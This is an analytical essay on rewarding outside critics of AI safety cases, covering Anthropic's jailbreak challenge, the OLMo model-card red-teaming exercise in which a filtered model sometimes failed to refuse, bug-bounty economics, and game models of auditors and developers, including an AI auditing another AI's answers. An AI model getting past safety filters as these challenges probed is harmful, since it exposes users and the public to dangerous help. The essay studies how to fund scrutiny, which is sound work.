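Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers, then challenged invited participants to get answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public with help from the bounty company HackerOne. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses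 to the Test* reports that four people got through every level and that Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Anthropic presented the first result as evidence that the filters worked, which is a legitimate use of a bounty. But the strength of that evidence depends on the searchers' skill, just as an inability argument depends on the skill of its red team. Participants in the public challenge found what those in the smaller one had missed, although the two challenges tested different versions of the filters.

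### Why most flaws in a safety case would earn nothing

If a developer claims that its filters stop novices from getting detailed help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak that reliably gets that help through the filters is a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the claim is false. OpenAI and Anthropic offer to pay for such jailbreaks, but not for showing that the test questions were too easy or that passing the test is weak evidence that the filters would stop real attackers.

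None of the five findings from the review of DeepMind's safety case clearly fits the terms of the bounty run by Google, DeepMind's owner. The reviewers criticised DeepMind's tests and premises, and did not make Gemini leak an email or take a harmful action. Google reserves the right to reward other security or abuse problems, but an objection to a premise does not fit that category well.

The required proof also suits bugs better than safety claims. In its announcement, OpenAI requires only attacks that hijack a user's agent or steal data to work at least half the time. The June critique calls this threshold far too high because a single success can do serious damage. The critique treats the rule as covering all submissions, but its objection is sound for the attacks the rule does cover.

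Suppose a developer claims that a certain kind of attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. A challenger makes 500 attempts and succeeds five times. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and the attempts were independent, the chance of five or more successes would be about one in 6,000. This is very good evidence that the claim is false, but the challenger's 1% success rate is far below the 50% threshold. An engineer who has to reproduce and fix a bug has reason to want a reliable example, but someone testing whether a safety claim is true should use the threshold in the claim.

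Grading severity raises a similar problem. After an incident with one of its models in 2026, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model.

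These are sensible measures of danger, but they don't measure how much of a safety case depends on the safeguard that failed. A minor jailbreak might show that the developer's monitoring misses a whole category of misuse, and the developer should then reconsider every conclusion that relies on the monitoring. A frightening jailbreak might leave the safety case intact if the developer never relied on the model's refusals.

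### Refuting the documentation of OLMo

The closest anyone has come to paying for flaws in a safety claim was a two-day exercise at DEF CON in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, invited hackers to refute the documentation of its Open Language Model, or OLMo. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *To Err is AI*. Several of them helped judge the entries, so this is the organisers' own account.

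The target was OLMo's model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately made claims in it that the model could not meet. They wrote that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while a separate filter, WildGuard, blocked the harmful ones. The card included test results as evidence. Hackers could win money by showing a gap between the claims and the evidence, which is close to what a defeater does.

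Each report had to show that the problem mattered, that the evidence supported it and that it contradicted the documentation. The exercise drew 495 participants and 200 reports, and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. Most of the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, so the developer was helping to judge its own claims. Volunteers argued on the hackers' behalf in discussions with the panel and helped them improve their reports.

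Most hackers attacked the filter rather than the argument. They typically submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful reply. The panel rejected most of these at the first stage because it wanted evidence of a systematic failure. Language models were already known to give bad answers sometimes, and one bad answer doesn't show that a model fails more often than its documentation implies. The researcher had drawn much the same lesson from OpenAI's contest two years earlier.

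The hackers found this discouraging, so during the first day the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. The panel then received many easy jailbreaks, since a skilled person could produce them in bulk, and by the end of the day it had stopped paying $50 for them.

One security engineer was annoyed by both the original standard and the later change. He kept talking to the judges, learned to assemble larger bodies of evidence and won two $500 awards, along with a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping some small reward for single examples, with limits. The advice is plausible, but it is based largely on one man's experience over a weekend.

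OLMo's model card appeared to cover every common use, which would include legal advice. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel then changed the card to exclude legal advice.

The claim about the model was too broad, though the model itself behaved much as one would expect and nobody had to break anything to find the flaw. The flaw would be a Grade B on the schedule in the previous section, since it forced a narrower claim. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, but the organisers had not shown it to participants. A bounty needs one authoritative statement of the claim partly to prevent this kind of confusion.

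Changing a sentence was an easy fix. McGregor and colleagues expect it to make harm from legal advice substantially less likely among responsible users, but they offer no measurement, and many users never read a model card. They also point out a weakness in how developers usually write model cards. Developers claim that a model is good for almost everything, then exclude uses one at a time as people find problems. Safety engineers tend instead to approve particular uses for which they have evidence. If a claim covers everything, challengers can keep finding omissions until the bounty money runs out. A narrower claim gives them less to attack and makes a successful attack more informative.

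Judging the reports took a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review. The panel got through 200 reports by applying quick checks first and fully reviewing only those that passed. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so a hacker could not hide attempts where the model had behaved well. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

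Some questions were beyond the panel's expertise. Whether a reply was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or country. The judges consulted legal specialists, and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. This rule would be demanding for a company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and schools, but it is sound, because a developer that cannot recognise a failure in some field has little basis for claiming that its model is safe there.

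While reviewing the reports, the judges also discovered that when the filter, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, it passed the request back to OLMo with instructions to refuse, and OLMo did not always refuse. The judges had expected a guaranteed refusal, so the hackers were attacking a weaker system than the judges had in mind and had no way to know it. The model card should have described the whole system, including how the organisers had connected its parts.

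None of this shows how hard it would be to refute a developer's carefully written claim. The organisers planned the event in three months and made the claims easy to attack. The Allen Institute had no launch to postpone if the hackers succeeded. But the exercise did lead people to produce evidence against written claims, and it led a developer to correct those claims during the event.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

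Two organisations that direct charitable money have offered prizes for criticising their reasoning rather than for breaking an AI model. GiveWell recommends charities partly based on published spreadsheets that estimate how much good a donation does. In 2022 it ran the Change Our Mind Contest for criticism of those estimates. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight smaller ones. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose earlier work had inspired the contest.

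The institute had argued that GiveWell was too optimistic about treating children for intestinal worms, because it assumed the resulting income gains would last for decades without fading. GiveWell said the criticism was likely to change some of its funding recommendations, at least marginally. A developer could respond to a defeater in the same way, by keeping its conclusion but relying on it less.

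Noah Haber won one of the two first prizes for arguing that GiveWell was misallocating money by failing to account properly for uncertainty. Because his objection applied to GiveWell's whole method, a bounty might have had to pay for it repeatedly instead of once, as a contest does.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, held its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. The contest covered two questions: how likely AI with roughly human abilities was to arrive by 2043, and how likely such AI, if it arrived by 2070, was to cause an existential catastrophe by escaping human control. A panel of the funder's staff judged 135 entries by how much they informed the panel's thinking, and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000.

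When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it warned that the judges did not endorse every winning argument and that another panel might reasonably have picked different entries. It did not announce revised answers to its two questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the winning entries changed its views, if at all. It would have been better to publish the panel's probabilities before and after reading the entries, although the panel might have felt some pressure to find a change if it knew it had to report one.

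A similar contest for a published safety case would suit many of the objections that current AI bounties don't cover. If it had offered $50,000 for the best critique, the DeepMind reviewers could have entered their whole analysis, and the judges could have compared it with other entries without deciding whether each finding was worth $25,000 or $250,000. But somebody usually wins a contest even if the safety case is sound, so the judges would have to rule separately on whether the case had a material flaw.

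A developer sponsoring a contest would also have different incentives from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Those funders wanted to spend their money well, and a good critic could help them do it. If they were wrong, they could send the next grant somewhere else. A developer that loses the argument may have to withdraw a product it spent a year building, so it has more reason than either funder to choose friendly judges or to hold the contest after the product is on sale.

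## How large a reward must be

A larger reward should attract more people to look for flaws, or lead the same people to look harder. Anyone setting up a bounty needs to know how much extra searching the money will buy, and whether that searching will turn up serious flaws or just more minor ones. The best measurements come from software security, where companies have run bounties since Netscape started one in 1995, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023).

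Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the amount supplied divided by the percentage change in the price. For a bug bounty, the amount is the number of valid bugs that people report each month, *Y*, and the price is the average reward per bug, *R*:

elasticity = (% change in *Y*) / (% change in *R*)

If rewards double and reports rise by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means reports rise by a larger percentage than rewards.

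### What Google got for tripling its top reward

Rewards in Google's main bug bounty hardly changed from 2013 until July 2024, when Google raised the maximum for a bug in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least important systems roughly where they were. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs reported before the raise with those reported in the six months after it, using 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. The comparison group is 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change. All six authors have a Google affiliation and the data are private, so outsiders cannot easily check the work.

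The response depended heavily on the kind of bug.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Severity is how damaging the attack is, and tier is how important its target is. Google's reviewers mark a report as high merit when its quality is exceptional. One bug can appear in several rows. The monthly figures for the top tier are calculated from the shares of bugs that Wang and colleagues report.

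Higher rewards had little effect on the total number of bugs, which rose by 37% while the average payment rose by 177%. The high-merit estimate is consistent with either a weak or a very strong response. Only the top-tier estimate is clearly above 1, and it reflects a rise from about one bug every three months to three a month. That is a huge percentage increase because the starting number was so small, and another doubling of rewards should not be expected to have a similar effect.

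The study's measure of the change also has problems. It uses the average reward that Google actually paid, which depends on what people happened to find. In the comparison programmes, this average rose by 76% even though the posted rewards stayed the same. The reward tables in the paper's appendix also show that Google redrew its categories when it raised the rewards, so reclassification may explain part of the jump in the top tier. It probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because high-merit reports, which reviewers mark separately, also tripled.

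To separate the effect of the raise from any existing trend, Wang and colleagues estimated how much the monthly count jumped when the raise took effect. For all bugs, the estimate was about 10 more a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the raise may have had no effect on the total. For the top tier, the estimate was 2.3 more a month, which was statistically significant. Google also moved its cloud products into a separate bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. With cloud bugs excluded, the total no longer rose, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. The raise probably brought in better bugs, but there is only weak evidence that it brought in more of them.

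After the rewards rose, the number of new researchers who reported something each month stayed about the same, but a small group of the newcomers were much more productive than earlier newcomers had been. Researchers who were already taking part also found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products and report them if the reward is worth the trouble of writing them up. Professionals hunt bugs for income, so they care how much each programme pays.

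Some of those professionals may have come from other companies' programmes. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, Google's main competitors did not change their rewards during the period, so Google's programme became more attractive compared with theirs. If every AI developer raised its rewards at once, they would compete for the same people, and each would probably gain less than Google did.

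### Why other studies find that money matters less

Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated in *Hacking for good* that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to rewards was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the typical programme on HackerOne. They used more than 50,000 valid reports from the company's records between August 2014 and January 2020. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its rewards would bring in less than one more. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers mostly want other things, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties without paying much. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells bounty programmes to companies, and it employed Ng.

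Sridhar and Ng counted a trivial bug and a disastrous one as one report each, and their estimate for all reports is close to Google's 0.21. The strong response at Google appears only when Wang and colleagues look at the best reports separately. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their estimate is probably too low because they could not control for severity. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners hardly respond to price, while the best hackers, who have many other opportunities, respond more.

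A low elasticity across all reports could therefore mislead someone designing a bounty for safety claims. If Grade C flaws are ten times as common as Grade A flaws, an average over both will mainly reflect how people who find Grade C flaws respond to rewards.

The number of bugs found depends on how long a programme has been running as well as on the size of the reward. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1 over *t* to the power 0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme finds about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Some programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

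When a researcher stayed with one programme, later bugs earned higher rewards on average, but the chance of finding another bug fell faster than the reward grew. Maillart and colleagues' estimates imply that the expected payoff from a tenth bug was about a third of that from the first. Their explanation is that each researcher has a particular set of skills and habits, and has little left to try after applying them to a piece of software. It is therefore better for researchers to move to new programmes and for programmes to find new researchers.

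This is compatible with the strong response at Google, because the elasticity measures the effect of changing the reward, while Maillart and colleagues describe the effect of a target's age. Google's bounty was old, and a large raise revived it. Later in 2025, the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off again. That may be because researchers had already found the easier ones, although other companies had raised their rewards by then and AI tools had changed how people hunted for bugs. When reports of flaws in its Chrome browser declined in 2012, Google had likewise raised the minimum reward, from $500 to $1,500, hoping that researchers would dig deeper, according to eWeek's *Google Boosts Bug Bounties as Fewer Chrome Flaws Found*.

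The studies disagree about whether new programmes take researchers away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each launch reduced an existing programme's reports by between one and two a month. Sridhar and Ng, with more data and a method meant to rule out reverse causation, found no significant effect. But an earlier version of the study by Sridhar, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes did take reports from existing ones, and it could not confirm that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. The elasticity was the same in both versions, so it deserves more trust than the other two results.

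People also search for flaws more when they have less other work. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia and colleagues, 2022) studied Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which left many security researchers out of work or on leave. Both submissions and the number of new researchers rose. This is discouraging for a bounty on safety claims, because the people best able to criticise an AI safety case could often work for an AI developer instead, and those developers currently have a great deal of money.

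### Why bounties look cheaper than staff

The usual case for bounties is that they cost less than employing people to find the same bugs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bugs, which made up 28% of the vulnerabilities it patched in Chrome. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 bugs, which made up 24% of those it patched in Firefox.

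SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the Chrome bounty cost $485 a day and the Firefox bounty $658, while one member of a browser security team would cost about $500 a day. Google received 371 bugs in released versions of Chrome through its bounty, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263.

Smaller programmes also look cost-effective. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, used data from around the start of 2019 to calculate that the average programme on HackerOne cost about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, or about $540 per report. Hiring one more software engineer in London would have cost about $65,000 in the first year. Like Sridhar and Ng, they found only a weak link between a programme's average bounty and the number of reports it received.

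These comparisons count what the company pays in rewards. As Sridhar and Ng point out, Walshe and Simpson's figure leaves out platform subscriptions, programme management and the work of sifting through reports. It also leaves out most of the hackers' work. A company that employs a tester pays her for the weeks when she finds nothing, but hackers in a bounty programme go unpaid for that time, so some of the apparent saving is unpaid labour.

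Many hackers can afford to look for flaws without a guaranteed reward. According to Sridhar and Ng, the vast majority work part time and 27% are full-time students. Finifter and colleagues found that most people rewarded by either browser programme had received only one reward, and that bounties typically pay less than a full-time job. Someone who gives up four months of professional work to study a safety case risks much more than a student who spends a few evenings on a website and learns something about websites even if they find no flaws.

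### What a challenger could expect to earn

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or 640 hours at 160 hours a month. Assuming a suitably skilled person could earn $150 an hour elsewhere, the review would cost $96,000 in lost income.

Suppose a challenger considers doing the same amount of work under the pay schedule introduced earlier, which offers $250,000 for a Grade A flaw and $25,000 for a Grade B flaw. They think they have a 10% chance of finding a Grade A flaw and expect to find one Grade B flaw on average. Their expected income is

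0.10 × $250,000 + 1 × $25,000 = $50,000.

This is $46,000 less than the work would cost them, so a competent challenger who needs the money will stay away. The advertised maximum is $250,000, but the challenger usually will not get it.

If the Grade B reward stayed at $25,000, the organiser would have to offer $710,000 for Grade A for the challenger to break even on average. Even then, a challenger who found one Grade B flaw and no Grade A flaw would lose $71,000. Few individuals could afford that bet more than once, which is one reason to cover the shortfall with a fee for the work rather than a bigger prize.

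The calculation so far treats the search as all or nothing, but a challenger can stop at any point. The DeepMind reviewers noticed many of the problems when they first read the case on their own. If the first week (40 hours, costing $6,000) brings a 40% chance of a Grade B flaw and a 1% chance of a Grade A flaw, its expected income is $12,500, and it is well worth doing. The remaining 600 hours would cost $90,000 and bring in an expected $37,500, so the challenger should stop after the first week. A reward schedule like this would probably pay for several quick readings of the safety case and no thorough ones. The organiser might then mistake a lack of Grade A findings for evidence that the case was sound.

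Competition makes the problem worse. On HackerOne, as Sridhar and Ng explain, only the first person to report a bug receives the reward, and hackers do little or nothing to coordinate their searches. If four equally good challengers each did the full review and would all find the same flaws, each would have a one-in-four chance of being first and could expect only $12,500. Together they would do $384,000 worth of work for $50,000. Even the quick reading would stop being worthwhile, because it costs $6,000 and each challenger's expected income from it would fall to about $3,100.

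Four people would not find exactly the same flaws. In the data that Maillart and colleagues studied, the number of bugs grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, which suggests that different researchers mostly found different bugs. If the four challengers' findings did not overlap, each could still expect $50,000. The real figure is probably between $12,500 and $50,000, and even $50,000 is below $96,000.

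An organiser can reduce the overlap without spending more on rewards. It could publish how many people have registered to examine each case, so that challengers can judge their chances. It could also reserve one part of the argument for each challenger for a few weeks, much as the DeepMind reviewers divided the case between two people. The person with the best idea about one part may then be working on another, but this seems better than having four people race to write the same report.

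A higher reward may still be worth paying. In the example near the start, a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw was worth $500,000 to the public, so paying one challenger an expected $96,000 for that chance is clearly worthwhile. Paying four challengers a total of $384,000 to find the same flaws is much harder to justify, because the last three add nothing. The organiser should want a few challengers who think differently from one another, and should pay each enough to do the work properly.

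Since nobody knows the right price in advance, the organiser could let the reward rise until somebody claims it. Maillart and colleagues describe such an auction, which the researcher Ozment proposed for software bugs. The reward starts low and grows steadily, and the first person to report a bug receives the current amount. Waiting brings more money but increases the risk that a rival will report first. If the Grade A reward started at $250,000 and grew by $20,000 a week, it would take 23 weeks to reach $710,000. By then the developer might have replaced the model. A challenger who found a flaw early would also have a reason to keep quiet while people were using the system. The auction therefore suits a long-lived argument, such as a general method for showing that models lack a dangerous ability, better than a safety case for one release.

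### What should carry over to safety arguments

The safest lesson from the software studies is to put extra money into the rewards for the most serious flaws. Most people who make minor objections will make them anyway, while people capable of finding a Grade A flaw are likely to have better-paid alternatives. After Google's raise, the share of bugs in its middle tier fell by about half, which suggests that researchers had moved to more valuable targets. That was probably good for Google, but several Grade B flaws can together seriously damage confidence in a safety case, so the organiser should not raise the top rewards so far that challengers lose interest in Grade B flaws.

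The limits Maillart and colleagues found on individual researchers should also apply to critics of safety cases. A critic who has spent a month on a safety case has probably used up their best ideas about it, whatever the reward. A developer that revises the case or releases a new model would do better to recruit some new challengers and tell them what has changed than to offer the old ones more money to read it again.

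The elasticities probably will not carry over to a bounty for safety arguments. Google already had hundreds of people looking for bugs, and its figures describe what happened when it paid them more. A bounty for safety arguments might start with almost no competent participants. If nobody will do a thorough review for an expected $50,000, raising that to $60,000 may have no effect, while raising it to $100,000 may bring in several people at once. An elasticity measured at one reward level would therefore be of little use in predicting the response at another.

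There may also be far fewer incidental researchers. Ordinary users can stumble on a security bug in Gmail or a jailbreak in a chatbot, but nobody is likely to discover by accident that a developer's test tasks do not support the conclusion it draws from them. Some people will read safety cases out of conviction or to build their reputation, and they may respond as weakly to money as HackerOne's hackers do. But it would be unwise to assume there are enough of them to make safety bounties as cheap as software bounties.

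Objections to an inference also cost more to judge, because they may have no simple, reproducible test case. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains that Mozilla began requiring one in March 2026 for every Firefox bug that earns a reward, partly to spend less time on "theoretical concerns". The organiser pays for the extra reading, but the challenger bears the uncertainty about the result. That uncertainty was large when the generous and strict judges graded the DeepMind findings. If a challenger expects a judge to wrongly reject half of their valid flaws, their expected income in the participation sum drops from $50,000 to $25,000. Clear rules and a predictable judge would then be worth as much to them as doubling every reward.

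The cost of searching may also change quickly. Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main study in 2024, before AI tools for finding and reporting bugs became common. If similar tools halved the time needed to review a safety case, the cost would fall to $48,000 and a lone challenger could just about break even on the original schedule. But rivals would have the same tools, and once a second challenger joined, each could again expect to lose money unless they found different flaws.

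## Paying for a search that may find nothing

The calculations so far used a fixed number of flaws. But one reason to pay challengers is to make developers more careful, and careful developers leave fewer flaws to find. A challenger who relies on bounties therefore earns less as safety cases improve.

Suppose a reviewer spends $96,000 examining a safety case and finds a serious flaw 60% of the time when there is one. The bounty needed to break even is $320,000 if half of all safety cases contain such a flaw, $1.6 million if one in ten does, and $16 million if one in a hundred does. An organiser who keeps the bounty at $320,000 will lose reviewers as safety cases improve.

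Losing a careful reader can do harm even when there is less left to find. If developers were careful only because they expected that reader to check their claims, they can stop being careful once the reader has gone.

### A game between reviewers and developers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Their reviewers are private regulators with a government licence, and every developer has to hire one. (In the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), they are auditors.)

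Each reviewer first chooses between careful and cheap methods. A reviewer who uses careful methods loses 1 before any government payment and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Cheap methods cost nothing extra but never detect an unsafe developer.

Developers see this choice and then decide how to behave. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some do only if their reviewer is careful. Unsafe development is faster, so an unsafe developer usually beats a safe rival to market unless a reviewer catches it and slows it down.

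Finally, the government pays the reviewers. It cannot tell careful reviewers from careless ones, and paying everyone the same amount would still leave careless reviewers earning 1 more than careful ones. Bova and colleagues compare paying a bounty of 1.2 for each catch with paying every reviewer a standing fee of 1.2 and taking it back from any who missed an unsafe developer they should have caught. The reviewer's average profit under each scheme is as follows.

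| Developers | Careful, bounty | Careless, bounty | Careful, withdrawable fee | Careless, withdrawable fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under the bounty, a careful reviewer makes these developers behave, so the reviewer finds nothing, collects no bounty and loses 1. A careless reviewer breaks even. Reviewers who realize this will choose cheap methods, and the developers will then cut corners. Under the withdrawable fee, the careful reviewer keeps 1.2, spends 1 and makes 0.2. The careless reviewer loses the fee when the government discovers the missed flaw, and ends up with nothing.

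The comparison seems a little unfair to the bounty, because 1.2 is too little to pay for careful work even when every developer is unsafe (−1 + 0.6 × 1.2 = −0.28). With a bounty of 2, the careful reviewer would make 0.2 in that case (−1 + 0.6 × 2). But against developers who behave when watched, the careful reviewer still loses 1 however large the bounty is, because they never catch anyone and so never collect it.

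The withdrawable fee does even worse than the small bounty against developers who are always unsafe. The −0.57 figure comes from a formula in which the reviewer keeps the fee only 36% of the time, presumably because two developers race each other and the reviewer has to catch both. The simulations may have used a different formula, because Bova reports that a payment of 2 makes careful reviewing worthwhile here, which is true if the reviewer keeps the fee 60% of the time but false at 36%. At 60%, the careful reviewer's loss would be 0.28, the same as under the bounty.

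Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 reviewers and 50 developers who tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. They concentrated on conditions where developers are tempted to cut corners but would do better collectively if nobody did. With the bounty, reviewers gave up careful methods in the long run and developers stayed unsafe. With the fee, many reviewers were careful, but not all, because once every developer is reliably safe, a careless reviewer makes 1.2 and a careful one 0.2 (top row of the table). Reviewers then get lazy and some developers go back to cutting corners, at which point the fee gives reviewers a reason to be careful again.

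### What the result depends on

In this game, developers know how careful their reviewer is before they act. That is plausible for a hired auditor, since the developer grants access, answers questions and can see how many people turn up, but less so for a public bounty, where the developer may not know who is reading.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a similar game in which neither side sees the other's choice first. Their players are two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers, but the algebra applies to people too. Let *r* be the auditor's reward for a catch, *k* the cost of an audit and *p* the share of the work that is sound. Leaving out penalties for false alarms, the auditor can expect to gain

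*r*(1 − *p*) − *k*

from each audit. With a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, auditing stops being worthwhile once half the work is sound. With a reward of 10, it remains worthwhile until 90% is sound. A larger bounty does improve behaviour in this version, although some bad work always remains, because auditors lose interest when there is too little to catch.

At the balance point that Agarwal and colleagues calculate, heavier fines reduce auditing but do not improve the quality of the work. Doubling what the other player loses by being caught halves the amount of auditing, because less auditing is then enough to offset the same temptation. They also point out that the players will not generally settle there, and recommend adjusting the rewards as behaviour changes.

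The complete collapse that Bova and colleagues found depends on developers seeing how hard reviewers work, but the gradual loss of interest does not.

Both games assume that developers cut corners deliberately. Many flaws in safety cases are probably honest mistakes, and a developer that believes its own argument may not repair it just because a careful reviewer is coming. Challengers would then always have something to find. A developer that behaves perfectly when watched is therefore a worst case for bounties, because it leaves challengers nothing to find.

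Bova thinks ordinary bug bounties mostly avoid the problem, because companies choose to offer them, are rarely punished when somebody finds a bug, and pay better researchers more. But Bova warns that a bounty could start to behave like the one in the game if a regulator punished or obstructed companies directly because of its results. A bounty on safety cases would come close to this if a Grade A flaw stopped a launch. That seems hard to avoid, because a flaw that defeats the main claim ought to stop the launch.

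In the game, the government always finds out when a careless reviewer lets an unsafe developer through. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability *d*. A careless reviewer facing developers who behave only when watched would then expect to make 1.2 × (1 − *d*), while a careful one would still make 0.2. Careful work is the better choice only if *d* is above about 83%. To make it the better choice when the government discovers half of all misses, the fee has to be more than 2. If the government discovers a tenth of them, the fee has to be more than 10.

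This assumption is the most worrying one for AI safety claims, because a claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe might be false for years without anyone noticing, especially if the catastrophe required unusual circumstances. Bova and colleagues accept that their fee works only if the government can monitor developers itself. But a government that could do that perfectly would have much less need for reviewers.

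Members of the same group have since looked for other ways to keep reviewers honest. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) considers commentators who act as watchdogs over regulators. Journalists could well expose a missed flaw, but they also have to decide whether a proper investigation is worth the cost, so they face the same problem of paying for a search that may find nothing.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added users to the game. Rewarding regulators for catching non-compliant developers again gave them less reason to do their job as more developers complied, and no reason once all of them did. But the overall result was milder than in 2023, as the reward produced some trustworthy development, provided the AI system was not too risky for its users.

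Their other solution was for users to reject AI systems whose regulator has a bad reputation. Regulators in this game are funded only when people adopt the system, so a regulator can gain from being careful even if there is nobody to catch. The equivalent for safety cases would be customers who refuse to buy a system until someone they trust has reviewed it. This is promising, but customers need to know which reviewers are careful. The group's more recent *Trust or Check?* (2026) does not model regulators as players with choices of their own, so it does not settle the matter.

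**Licensed reviewers.** In the main simulations, an unsafe developer that is caught slows to half the speed of a safe one. An ordinary challenger can't slow a developer unless the scheme's rules provide that power. Each developer in the game also has its own reviewer, so it is clear who is responsible if unsafe behavior is missed. In a public bounty, nobody has agreed to read any particular part of the safety case, and there is no fee to take back. A withdrawable fee therefore suits a few commissioned reviewers, while a bounty can be open to everyone else.

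When Bova reduced the number of developers from 50 to 10, the fee deterred less unsafe behaviour. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the main simulations probably overstate how well the fee would work in practice.

### Combining a fee with a bounty

Bova also tried mixing the two payments. When the bounty made up 20% of the total, the system collapsed, while at 10% it still worked, though slightly less well. The size of the fee could explain the collapse more simply than a problem with mixtures in general. Careful work costs 1. If the total stayed at 1.2, the fee was 0.96 in the first mixture, which is too little to cover that cost, and 1.08 in the second.

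An organiser could instead add a bounty to the full fee. With a fee of 1.2 and a bounty of 1, a careful reviewer still makes 0.2 from developers who behave when watched. Against developers who are always unsafe, the careful reviewer now makes 0.03 if the chance of keeping the fee is 36%, or 0.32 if it is 60%. A careless reviewer makes nothing in either case. On these numbers, combining the two payments is better than using either alone, although it costs more. Bova also found that very generous payments can lead reviewers to slow developers down when the risk is too low to justify it.

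Nobody knows how well this would work with real auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found little evidence about alternatives to having the developer pay, and did not recommend a payment model. ERROR, a programme that pays people to look for mistakes in scientific papers, already combines a base fee with a bonus.

The challenger in the earlier example would do $96,000 worth of work for an expected $50,000 in bounties. A reading fee of $46,000 makes up the difference, but only while safety cases stay as flawed as the example assumes. If they improve and the expected bounties fall to $25,000, the fee has to rise to $71,000. If the challenger expects to find nothing, the fee has to cover the full $96,000. An organiser who wants scrutiny to continue as safety cases improve should plan to pay larger fees.

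Paying the fee unconditionally gives challengers a reason to sign up but no reason to finish the review. The first week of work was the most productive, with an expected $12,500 in bounties for $6,000 of time. A challenger who takes the $46,000 fee and stops after that week comes out $52,500 ahead on average, while one who does the whole review only breaks even.

Paying only on completion helps, but a fee of $46,000 is then slightly too low, because the challenger could ignore the contract, read for a week in the hope of a bounty and expect to make $6,500. The fee for completing the review therefore has to be at least $52,500.

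At the example's fee of $52,500, the organiser could not replace the checks with a threat to take the fee back if somebody later finds a Grade A flaw that the reviewer missed. Suppose that a full review catches 60% of such flaws, as in the game. The example gave a full review a 10% chance of finding one, so about 17% of cases must contain one, and a careful reviewer misses it in about 7% of cases. A reviewer who stops after a week has a 1% chance of finding it and misses it in about 16% of cases, which is only nine percentage points more. Even if every miss came to light, that reviewer would expect to lose only about $4,700 more of the fee than a careful one would. Skipping the remaining work saves them $52,500, even after allowing for the bounties they give up. The fee would have to exceed $580,000 for this threat to work by itself.

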